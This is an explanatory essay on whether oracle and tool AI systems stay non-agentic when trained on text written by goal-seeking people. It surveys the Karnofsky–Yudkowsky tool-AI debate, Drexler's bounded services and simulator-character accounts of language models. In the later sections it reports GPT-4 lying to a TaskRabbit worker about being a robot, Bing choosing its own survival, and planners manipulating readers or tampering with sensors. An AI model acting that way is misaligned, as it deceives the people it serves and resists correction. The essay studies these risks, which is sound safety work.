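# Whether an oracle or tool AI can stay non-agentic when its training data describes agents

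## Oracles, tools and agents, and why the training data matters

An oracle AI only answers questions. A tool AI calculates and displays options and leaves every action to a person. Researchers have proposed both as safer than an AI agent, a system that chooses its outputs to bring about particular outcomes. An agent with a badly chosen goal may work against people, while a system that only answers questions or displays options seems to have no reason to. But large language models, the most capable systems available for either role, learn from text written by people, who are agents. That text is full of aims, plans, bargaining and deceit. Critics argue that training on it reintroduces agency, whatever the designers intended.

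A pocket calculator is an oracle with a very narrow subject. Someone types in a sum, and the calculator displays a number and does nothing else. The standard example of a tool is Google Maps, which Karnofsky (2012) used in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The software scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, and the driver may follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A self-driving car is an agent because it may run the same route calculation but then steers and brakes to reach the destination.

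The tool differs from the agent here because a person decides whether to act on its calculation. The difference between an oracle and a tool is smaller, since a displayed route is also an answer to a question. Karnofsky distinguished the two by how they work internally. The oracles he had read about had a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes, which the system tries to raise), and people hoped to keep them confined. His tool had no such function, so he argued that it would have no reason to trick anyone.

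The name "oracle AI" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that hosted much of this debate. The idea came up there every now and then, according to the essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found that even an AI confined to answering questions presents considerable challenges. The tool proposal grew out of a phone call and emails in May 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published as an edited transcript. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI; Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, supported the institute. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions should not simply report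 them. The following year he made the idea a central objection to the institute's work, and Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute that tool AI had similar difficulties of specification and safety, as LessWrong summarizes it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then discussed oracles and tools alongside two other "castes" of AI, genies and sovereigns, in a chapter that the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarizes.

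### How a language model is made

In one of the 2011 emails, Karnofsky sketched his system as a two-line program. One line applies a prediction function to some data and a hypothetical action, and the other prints the result. The sketch doesn't specify the data. For a language model the data is text, and the rest of the argument depends on how the model learns from it.

Developers begin with pre-training. They collect a very large body of text and split it into words or pieces of words. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, takes the opening of a passage as input and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks up the word that did come next and computes a loss, the penalty for that guess: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual word.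 If the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.5 after "the cat sat on the", and the word was "mat", the loss is about 0.69. If it gave "mat" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Averaged over a text of T words, the loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

and the program adjusts the parameters, over and over, in whatever direction lowers it.

This loss is lowest, on average, when the network's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If "mat" follows in 70 percent of such passages and "sofa" in 30 percent, the network minimises its average loss by giving them probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3. Shifting those probabilities to favour a more pleasing or more useful ending raises the loss.

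The network itself produces only probabilities. To get text, a short program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage, and runs the network again on the longer passage. This process, called sampling, turns a forecast of what somebody would write into a piece of writing. An answer may take hundreds of draws.

A model fresh from pre-training continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, usually by training it on example dialogues (instruction tuning) and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, human raters or an automatic check score them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pre-training lowers L on text that already exists and that no prediction can alter, whereas reinforcement learning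 raises the expected reward E[r(x, y)], where x is the prompt and y is an answer the model wrote. This matters here because the score depends on what the model's own output achieves, even if that is only a rater's approval. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, name these two pressures, continuing truncated texts and pleasing human labelers, as the main forces of learning in current general-purpose AI.

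### Three components of agency

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, leads work on a non-agentic predictor called the Scientist AI at the nonprofit LawZero. The design is based on an account of agency with three components, each of which comes in degrees. The 2025 paper sets out this account, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) restates it.

A system's affordances are the actions it can take. A bathroom scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A system is goal-directed if it prefers some outcomes in the world to others and favours behaviour that brings about the preferred ones. A chess engine is goal-directed because it ranks winning above losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning from what one knows.

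The account of goal-directedness is stricter than it sounds, as one of LawZero's examples shows. On this view, a classifier trained on the logarithmic loss has no preference, because the loss only pushes it to match what it observes, but doubling the weight on one class gives it a preference. For example, if 30 percent of some type of message is spam, a spam filter minimizes the ordinary loss by predicting a probability of 0.30. If errors on spam count double, it minimizes the loss by predicting about 0.46. The filter now leans towards calling things spam for a reason unrelated to how much spam there is. This is a minimal kind of preference that involves no planning, and one may doubt whether "goal" is the right word, but something other than the evidence has started to shape the output.

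Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that eliminating any one of the three components (intelligence, affordances or goal-directedness) would be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing one "substantially reduces" the associated risks. The weaker claim is better, because nobody can reduce affordances to zero in a system that is meant to be useful. Bengio and colleagues illustrate zero affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome and cannot act on the world at all, but people with that condition can often still move their eyes, and at least one dictated a memoir by blinking. An oracle whose answers anybody reads has a much wider channel for affecting the world, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even an AI confined to an isolated computer keeps some affordances through its human operators. LawZero therefore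 restricts both affordances and goal-directedness, and keeps the intelligence.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls a system "not an agent" may mean that it cannot act, that it has no goals, or that it never behaves like something with goals. One of these can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Whether a system can act depends on its affordances, and listing what it is connected to goes a long way towards settling the question. But a system that effectively cannot act may still have a goal. For example, a chess engine that only displays its best move cannot move the pieces, but it still selects moves to win.

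It is harder to establish whether a system has goals than whether it can act, because a list of its connections doesn't reveal its goals. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a language model trained purely to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictive model. Even if they are right, that model can act once it is connected to an email account.

The claim that a system never behaves like something with goals is about its outputs on every input it might receive, and a purely predictive language model does badly by that standard. Given the first half of a thriller in which a blackmailer sits down to write to his victim, a good predictor will produce a competent blackmail letter. The letter aims at getting money, even though nothing in the model's loss depends on whether anyone pays. The blackmailer is a simulated agent, a character whose behaviour the predictor reproduces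 while continuing a text. The result is implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify. LawZero acknowledges in a footnote to the 2026 paper that sampling from such a model often yields agentic behaviour through imitation, because humans are agents.

Definitions have not always helped. Bostrom's book, as a participant in the reading-group discussion *Superintelligence 16* quotes it, defines a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". The model that wrote the blackmail letter fits that definition, since nobody designed the blackmailing behaviour. One participant in the discussion noted that any process can be described as having a goal (Google Maps "wants" to arrange pixels so that they show the shortest route), and another replied that if everything has goals, having them cannot be what makes a system dangerous. The concern is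 adaptive planning towards the goal. That seems right, and it means that a test for goal-like behaviour should look for outputs that adjust to obstacles, because a sentence in which somebody wants something isn't enough evidence.

### The argument from training data

The critics' case can now go into four premises.

1. Agents write most of the text that is useful for training. (Hardly disputed.)
2. Predicting that text well requires modelling its writers' goals and plans. (Largely accepted, though how much detail it takes is open.)
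3. A system that models goals and plans can reproduce them in its output. (Disputed.)
4. Reproduced plans have effects once people or software act on them. (Accepted as it stands; how often anyone will make the connection is disputed.)

If all four hold, a system trained only to predict text can affect the world as an agent would, even though nobody built it to be one.

Training on something other than human writing might avoid the first premise. Measurements of falling apples, for example, have no author with a purpose, and LawZero itself uses the laws of physics as its model of prediction without preference. But Fornasiere and colleagues also say that much of the knowledge such a system needs lies in the accumulated text of human civilization. They acknowledge that people write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, so a predictor trained directly on this text learns how agents pursue goals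 through language as well as facts about the world. They thereby concede most of the second premise too, since knowing what a negotiator wants helps a great deal in predicting the next line of the negotiator's email.

The serious disagreement is over the third premise. Bengio and colleagues insist that modelling agents does not require the modeller to be one, and this is surely correct for people: a detective can anticipate a burglar without taking up burglary. They say just as plainly that a language model trained to imitate humans is imitating agents, and that it may infer a goal which the prompt never mentions and generate words to enact it. The two statements are compatible. The detective reports what the burglar would do, whereas the sampled model writes the burglar's next line. A critic will reply that the plan is present in either case and that a differently worded question would bring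 it out. On the word "can", then, the critic has the better of it, and the live dispute is about whether a suitable objective and suitable questions can keep a predictor to the detective's role. (A stronger version of the premise, on which the system comes to hold the goals as its own, is a separate matter. The argument does not need it.)

The 2011 emails between Tallinn and Karnofsky are still worth reading on the fourth premise. Tallinn imagined a simple "master" program that repeatedly asks an oracle which packets to send to the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends them. Although the oracle only answers questions, the two programs together form an optimizer with a horrible goal. Karnofsky agreed that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to gain power. He also thought that hooking one's car up to Google Maps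 was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". That was reasonable for navigation software in 2011, but it has not held for language models. Bengio and colleagues describe leading companies building systems to plan and act across almost every task that people perform. Software that calls a model repeatedly and passes on its outputs, known as a scaffold, works the same way as Tallinn's master program, though for a better purpose.

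Keeping a predictor an oracle or a tool therefore requires a series of decisions. The builder first decides what the system may output and whether its calculation is separate from any action. The builder then chooses which text to include in the training data and in what form, followed by the training objective, which determines whether anything besides accuracy improves the score. The next decisions are which questions the system will take, since a request for a plan invites the answer an agent would give, and which tests could show that the system has goals or behaves as if it had. Finally, at deployment, somebody chooses the people and programs that will receive the outputs. Tallinn's master program is one such program, and it would work just as well with an oracle whose builder had made every earlier decision carefully.

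## Separating the calculation from the action

Most software separates the code that works out what to do from the code that does it, and Karnofsky based his case for tool AI on this fact. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints his argument, describes a tool and an agent as two-step programs that both start by calculating, from a fixed data set D, which action A would maximize a parameter P. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows A to a person, along with other actions that score well and any intermediate results, which it would probably have. If the programmers can tell where the calculation ends, they can add either second step.

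Neither of the tool's steps instructs the computer to raise P in the world. Karnofsky therefore called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something. The tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be a mistake rather than an attempt to deceive the user.

### The program, line by line

The emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn contain a fuller program than the two-line sketch. In condensed notation, it runs:

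```
U = build_utility(request)
best = −∞
for each action a in A:
    outcome = predict(a, D)
    if U(outcome) > best:
        best = U(outcome)
        choice = a
report(choice)
```

Suppose a driver asks for the quickest way to the airport. The first line turns the request into a scoring rule U, minus the number of minutes. The list A holds three routes: a toll motorway, a ring road and the streets through the town centre. For each route, `predict` uses the maps and traffic records in D to estimate the journey time, and returns 32, 38 and 45 minutes. The scores are −32, −38 and −45, so the loop ends with the motorway stored as `choice`. The last line shows the motorway on a map, along with its $6 toll.

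The driver hadn't thought about tolls and now adds that saving a dollar is worth two extra minutes. The program rebuilds U and runs again. The motorway now scores −32 − 12 = −44, so the program recommends the ring road, which scores −38. The main attraction of the design is that the driver can correct a badly specified goal before anything happens on the road. Replacing `report(choice)` with `execute(choice)` would turn the program into an agent, which would already have paid the toll.

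Some critics told Karnofsky that a good forecast needs fresh data, and that collecting data is an action. He answered that the tool treats its data set D as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can display a recommendation to collect it, along with the reasons.

Karnofsky thought only `predict` had to do anything beyond what people and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him, Tallinn named `predict`.

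### Four components without a mechanism

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) worried about nearly every line of the tool AI proposal. He called four of its components "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they would work. The program has to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict consequences, find a good plan without trying every plan, and explain the plan to the user.

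His argument about search is the most concrete. The loop above checks every action in A, and Google Maps doesn't do that even for roads. A programmer would start with a standard method called A* search. It repeatedly extends the partial route n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, A* finds the cheapest route. When that takes too long, the programmer can multiply h by a weight w greater than 1, which makes the search head more directly for the destination. The result may then cost up to w times the optimum. If w is 1.5 and the best route takes 40 minutes, the program may display one that takes 60.

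Checking every option is far harder in open-ended planning. A plan with 20 decisions and 10 options at each has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of moves does, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer.

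The plan a user sees depends on which plans the search can easily reach as well as on U, so a user who specified U perfectly still wouldn't know what kind of plan to expect. A planner that outperforms people on hard problems also can't be a simple loop. People found 20-move solutions to the Rubik's Cube by studying its structure and writing new programs, not by intuition. Yudkowsky argued that a superhuman planner would need the same ability to do original research and write its own code. Karnofsky's list of functions suggests a much simpler system.

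The dispute about the world model continued in the comments, where Karnofsky proposed trying the tool idea on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which predicts its observations by weighing all the computer programs that might produce them. His plan was to compute AIXI's best policy, print it with a fixed procedure, ask what effects it would have, and revise it until it looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only score its own sensor readings. "The driver reaches the airport" isn't a sensor reading, so the nearest available goal is a signal from some arrival detector, and tampering with the detector would score as well as driving there. The programs inside AIXI may also represent the world in terms that no person would recognize.

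Karnofsky answered that ordinary software handles both problems. Google Maps has limited inputs, and a dump of its calculations would mean nothing to him, but the route map makes its predictions clear. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest. It blended 107 algorithms, and explaining why it recommended a particular film would be much harder. Karnofsky is right that a useful display needn't expose the internal workings. But the route map works partly because drivers already know what roads are and can see if one is closed. People shown a new kind of plan in an unfamiliar field would have neither that background knowledge nor a way to check the plan by looking.

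### Harmful plans that nothing wants

Bostrom's 2014 book adds that a search can return a harmful plan even if nothing in the system wants harm. A search returns whatever scores well by its formal criterion, and the more options it can reach, the more likely it is to find one that meets the criterion in a way nobody intended. Bostrom cites an evolutionary search that researchers used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit met the specification by acting as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, so it would have been useless anywhere else.

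A commenter on Karnofsky's objection made the same point with a joke. Someone asks the tool for peace on earth and presses Enter to carry out its suggestion, and two years later there are only crickets.

Karnofsky would answer that people read the plan before they press Enter. This is a safeguard when the harm is visible in the plan, as the toll was, but a much weaker one when the reader can't check the plan. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The people reading the report can't even confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. If the protein also does something terrible that U didn't penalize, the report may be honest and the users may still go ahead. So this objection applies to any planner that reports, including the one Karnofsky described.

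Bostrom also worried that a sophisticated search, which has to manage its own work, may find that more computing power would help. Tallinn had raised a similar concern with Karnofsky in 2011, asking what an oracle would do with a really hard question, such as whether a given program ever halts, and what would guarantee that its attempt to answer had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky's program, as written, offers some guarantee because no line in it acquires anything. That guarantee weakens if `predict` invents and runs programs of its own, which Yudkowsky thought the hard problems would require. In that case, the builder has to limit what the calculation can access while it runs, as well as what happens to its result.

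### Choosing an explanation by its effect

Yudkowsky thought the last line of the program, `report(choice)`, concealed another optimizer, though it looks harmless. If a user asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the complete answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. The program has to leave most of them out, and choosing what to include requires information about what matters to the user. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the program had no information that people value music, it might not list the loss among the plan's effects.

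Suppose the designers have the program model the user, predict how the user will respond to each possible explanation, and choose an explanation based on those predictions. The explanation is then an action on the user. Yudkowsky used an example from a commenter named Viliam_Bur. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon and says this forecast is 99.999 percent reliable. It gives this answer because it predicts that the patient will commit suicide after reading it, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

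In an invented example, an outcome scores 100 points if the disease is gone, minus one point for every thousand dollars spent. An accurate description of a $30,000 treatment that works in 80 percent of cases is worth 80 − 30 = 50 points if the patient takes the advice. The announcement of certain death is worth 100, because the patient's death ends the disease and costs nothing. An accuracy check doesn't rule out this answer, because the patient does die soon. (How to train a predictor that gains nothing from such self-fulfilling answers is a separate problem.) Yudkowsky thought the other obvious criteria failed too. A program that scores reports by how well things turn out may tell useful falsehoods, and if it scores them by how happy the user is, it can raise the score by talking the user into taking drugs.

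If the same bad scoring rule is run through Karnofsky's original loop, which ranks things the patient could do, suicide again comes out on top with 100 points. But this time the last line prints that recommendation. The patient, who wanted to live and thought this too obvious to mention, sees what is wrong and corrects the request, as the driver did with the toll. Both programs use the same faulty rule, but when the program selects its words for their effect, the one person who could have caught the fault doesn't see it.

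The patient example counts against a planner that chooses its reports based on what readers will do. Karnofsky had instead proposed a fixed procedure for printing and answering questions, with no utility function behind it. Yudkowsky conceded in the comments that a superhuman planner whose thoughts people could read was "not unthinkable", though he expected it to be hard to build. That seems fair, since the designer has to find a way for the system to give useful explanations without considering how the reader will react.

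### Advice scored as if someone follows it

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out part of the answer. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes advice optimized to produce a result from advice optimized to produce a result on condition that the client accepts it. For a plan a and a message m describing it, an adviser of the result-seeking kind maximizes

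P(accept | m) · V(a) + (1 − P(accept | m)) · V(refuse)

where V is the expected value of what follows. Say that following the plan is worth 80 and refusing it is worth 0. A plain description that 30 percent of clients would accept scores 24, and a slanted one that 80 percent would accept scores 64. The adviser has a reason to slant. An adviser that maximizes V(a) alone gives the plan 80 points whatever the wording, so slanting the description gains nothing.

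This removes the incentive to manipulate, but it doesn't make the description good. Drexler says that avoiding perverse plans still depends on the quality of the options and their assessment. The designer also has to define "on condition that" carefully. Another commenter on Karnofsky's objection asked whether `predict` considers what would happen if people carried out the action or what would happen if the computation output it. Under the second reading, the score again includes the effect of announcing the action. Plain statistical conditioning also causes trouble. Suppose fitter patients are more likely to accept a risky operation. An adviser that scores the operation by how well it goes among those who accept can then raise the score by using an alarming description that puts off frail patients. V(a) has to be the value of the operation for this patient if they were to have it, regardless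 of what led to the decision.

### Bounded services

Drexler's larger proposal, comprehensive AI services, replaces the single general planner with many systems that each perform a task. His example is a translator, which might draw on vast knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but whose job ends once it has turned one text into another. Drexler argues that if developers optimize such a system for quality and efficiency, its computation will go into translating, because any other computation would be wasted. Services that specialize in development build the new services, so no system has to rewrite itself.

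He applies this to planning, using engineering design as an example. One component talks with the client, and another turns the client's informal wishes into technical specifications. A core process generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. The surviving designs are screened further before anyone builds them. None of these components has the task of optimizing the state of the world. People take part throughout, because all design work involves finding out what the client wants.

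The arrangement partly addresses Bostrom's search problem. In Karnofsky's loop, a person sees only the request and the finished plan. Drexler's designers can inspect the specification before the search begins, and separate systems can criticize the results. That gives people more chances to catch an error, but a design that passes every test may still cause a harm that nobody thought to test for.

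Drexler also explains why people might keep the final decision. A missile defence system has no time to consult anyone, but strategic plans take months or years, so a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options for people to choose from. He acknowledges that competition may favour advice that appeals over advice that helps, that people could use comprehensive AI services to build agents, and that the conditions for keeping agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services need further study. His claim that advanced capability doesn't require an agent is compatible with people building agents anyway.

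Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, updates the argument for language models. Evolution selected whole organisms that kept themselves alive, so every animal's intelligence serves survival. Training selects parameters that do well on tasks and doesn't score whether the system itself persists. Drexler concludes that AI systems by default show "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task or a role. Models can draw up alternative plans without being committed to any of them. People then choose a plan, and other systems carry it out with limited authority and resources. He accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of people, design choices or economic pressure can produce goal-directed behaviour, but regards these as specific causes that developers can address.

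In *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares, who later led the institute that Karnofsky had criticized, argues that long tasks require "wanting". He means this behaviourally: the system keeps steering towards some target when obstacles come up. A commenter on the post objected that he could devise plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that this changes the question from whether one can plan for Y without wanting Y to whether one can plan without wanting anything.

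The distinction is a good one, but it weakens Karnofsky's argument less than it might seem to. A planner may have to pursue the goal of finding a plan persistently, without having any goal about whether anyone uses it. A chess engine, for example, finds ways around the defences in the positions it examines but does nothing to stop a user from closing the program. It is much less clear whether the same holds for a system that spends weeks on open-ended research, because such a system meets obstacles outside its calculation as well as inside it.

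### Planners written by hand and models trained on text

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were arguing about a program that somebody would write, and neither considered a network that learns to predict human writing. Karnofsky expected researchers to work out how humans make predictions and then run the same method on better hardware. He doubted that trial and error could produce general intelligence, because that approach seemed to need a perfect simulation of the real world. Yudkowsky mentioned neural networks as systems that can't readily explain their outputs, but his detailed examples were mostly algorithms that people had designed.

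In a language model, one network performs the functions of all four of Yudkowsky's components. No line of code contains U or the list of actions, and no loop compares scores. This has reduced some of the old difficulties. A model trained on a lot of text will usually recognize that a patient who asks for a cheap cure also wants to survive the treatment. Recognizing this doesn't guarantee a good answer, but the first difficulty is now much weaker as an objection about comprehension.

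The separation between calculation and action has held up fairly well. A language model's output is only text until a person or program acts on it, even if the text is a command to delete files. The separation between calculation and report has not held up as well. In Karnofsky's program, `report` reads the stored value of `choice`, so the display shows what the calculation found. When a user asks a language model why it recommended the ring road, the model generates an explanation by the same sampling process that produced the recommendation, and nothing in the design ensures that the explanation is accurate.

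A language model can also learn to choose words for their effect on readers, even if no one programs it to. Reinforcement learning on raters' approval rewards answers for their effect on the raters. Pre-training doesn't, but a model can imitate a salesman's persuasion just as it imitated the blackmailer's threats. In a 2025 essay, Drexler calls this kind of learning mimicry, and he includes self-preservation and the pursuit of power among the patterns a model can pick up this way. He considers this less dangerous than a built-in drive because learned patterns depend on context and developers can modify them. He bases this argument on how training works and offers no experiment to show how reliably developers can modify the patterns.

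## How predicting agents can turn into behaving like one

To imitate a salesman's persuasion, a language model first has to pick up that a salesman is writing. Training texts rarely state what their authors want, but the wording gives clues, and a predictor that uses the clues gets a lower loss than one that ignores them. If authors come in several types, the best possible prediction is

p(next word | text) = Σ p(type | text) · p(next word | type, text)

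where the sum runs over the types. Here p(type | text) is the probability that an author of that type wrote the text so far, and p(next word | type, text) is the probability that such an author would continue with the word in question. A type can be any feature of the author that affects what comes next, such as an occupation, a belief or an aim.

Suppose dealers who want to sell a car write 20 percent of the posts on a website about used cars, and owners who are just describing their cars write the other 80 percent. A new post opens with "You won't find a cleaner one", which is nine times likelier from a dealer than from an owner. By Bayes' rule,

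p(dealer | text) = (0.2 × 9) / (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.8 / 2.6 ≈ 0.69

so the predictor should now put the chance that a dealer is writing at 69 percent. If dealers follow this phrase with the word "Call" half the time, and owners do so 5 percent of the time, "Call" should get a probability of 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.36. A predictor that ignored the phrase and stuck with 20 percent would arrive at 0.14, and its average loss on such posts would be higher.

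The formula only specifies which probabilities a network has to produce to do well on text by mixed authors. Nobody programs a language model with a list of author types or instructs it to compute this sum, so experiments are needed to find out whether networks produce these probabilities by representing the author.

### Signs of the author inside the network

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tried this on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, without labeling the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network to predict them.

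Of the articles the network generated, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 percent with a B-type author and 36 percent only with an O-type author. Because the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, a network that had learned only the overall frequencies would have mixed A and B beliefs in nearly every article. A simple linear classifier also predicted the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth word with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89 percent of the time. The network had therefore stored information about the author, and that information affected what it generated.

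Andreas found similar results in published work on real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One neuron predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 percent of the answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these two prompts gave information about the test questions. In terms of the formula, the prompts changed p(type | text), and the answers changed with it.

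The experiments cover only simple features of authors. The invented encyclopedia's authors list facts and pursue no goals, and an opinion about a pair of trousers is much simpler than a plan. Andreas says that the experiments show "narrow slices" of belief and desire, useful for specific tasks. He also denies that the encyclopedia network as a whole is an agent, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next.

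### How sampling carries out a plan

When a network predicts that the next word in a post selling a car will probably be "Call", it is only forecasting what the author would write. But once the sampling program adds the word to the post, the network processes it as though the author had written it.

In the used-car example, a dealer is ten times as likely as an owner to write "Call". If the program draws that word, the probability that a dealer is writing rises from 69 to 96 percent, and if it draws any other word, the probability falls to 54 percent. The average over many runs is still 69 percent, so sampling doesn't favour dealers overall. Within a single run, though, each draw adds evidence about the author, so after a few sentences the network is usually in effect writing as a dealer or as an owner, depending on the early draws.

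Plans develop in the same way. Suppose the prompt describes someone who badly needs money by Friday. The program is likely to continue with a plan for getting it. People who have just written down a plan often take the first step, so the program is then likely to write that step. If the step is an emailed request and the recipient refuses, the refusal goes into the text too, and the program predicts what such a person would try next. The loop as a whole adjusts to obstacles, even though each pass through the network only predicts one word.

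*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses such a case from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The testers gave the model access to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and it asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason in a private monologue, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The human-written prompt supplied the goal, but the intention to lie first appeared in the model's monologue, and once it was there, the lie was an obvious continuation of the text. OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-4, so we can't tell from this case how much of the behaviour came from predicting text.

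In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern says he considered the danger of planning inside a tool AI mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training on prediction alone. He adds that imitation learning is a kind of reinforcement learning that works from a fixed record of behaviour. This is right in the sense that a network can learn a skill from records of skilled people, but the prediction loss doesn't reward success. If the record contains failed sales pitches, training teaches the network to reproduce them as faithfully as good ones.

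### The predictor and its characters

It is not obvious who lied to the TaskRabbit worker. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) addresses such questions by distinguishing a simulator from the characters it produces, which it calls simulacra. The simulator consists of the pre-trained network, the sampling program and a user interface. The paper takes these terms from Janus, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong. On this account, the simulator relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to people, governing them all without favouring any.

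A character is also less definite than an actor's part. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a user tries to guess what object a chatbot is thinking of. A human player would choose an object and keep to it, but the chatbot only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the second reply may name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. The same applies to motives. If an honest clerk or a swindler could equally well have written the chatbot's replies so far, there may be no fact about which of them the user is talking to until the conversation goes further.

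A user can draw out a character that the developers didn't intend. They describe a polite assistant in a short opening prompt, but the conversation soon adds to that description or overrides it. The model fills in the rest from its training text, which includes characters such as rejected lovers and computers that attack people to save themselves. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues interpret this as role play based on training text in which nearly everyone who says "I" is a person who can die.

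They hold that the simulator has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense", but they don't conclude that it is safe. In one of their examples, a criminal prompts a chatbot to play a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To stay in character, the chatbot has to lie to the first buyer about the age and to the second about the mileage, so the deception adapts to what each victim knows. They say that if a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, a victim who has lost real money will not care that the chatbot was only playing a part.

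Their account covers models before any reinforcement learning. They warn that such training may blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters. They cite experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which some forms of training on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic extend the account to finished assistants. They propose that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

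In one demonstration, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and they wrote the start of its reply themselves, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model then said its goal was making paperclips, a stock example of a disastrous AI goal in fiction and in writing about AI risk. They think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had encouraged this particular goal. It is far more likely that the network filled in the goal that AI characters with secret goals usually have. The example shows a goal coming from descriptions of agents in the training text without being named in the prompt. It doesn't show that the model had a hidden goal, because the researchers had put the idea of a secret goal into its reply.

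### Predicting an author can take more skill than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that the task of predicting text does not limit a predictor to the abilities of the people who wrote it, though the role-play account may suggest that it does. For example, a web page might list the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote the entry "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a predictor is given 8633 first and has to factor it. Yudkowsky concedes that no language model will manage this for very large primes, but the example shows that predicting a text can be harder than producing it.

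Human error is another example, because a person makes a mistake without effort, but predicting it requires knowing that person's habits well. An actress who could foresee all of someone's errors could play that person perfectly without being prone to the same errors. Writers also spend hours on passages that a network has to predict in a fixed number of steps per word. Yudkowsky infers from this that a network good at predicting text probably wouldn't think as people do.

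Several readers objected to parts of the argument in comments on the essay. One said that the argument is about the training task, while the title makes a claim about the trained network. Another accepted the conclusion but thought the comparison between predicting text and "being an actual human" was invalid. Defenders replied that the essay makes only the narrower point that prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a network reaches human ability. That claim seems right, and it is a reason not to expect the limits of human authors to keep a text predictor weak, but it doesn't establish how capable any given network will become.

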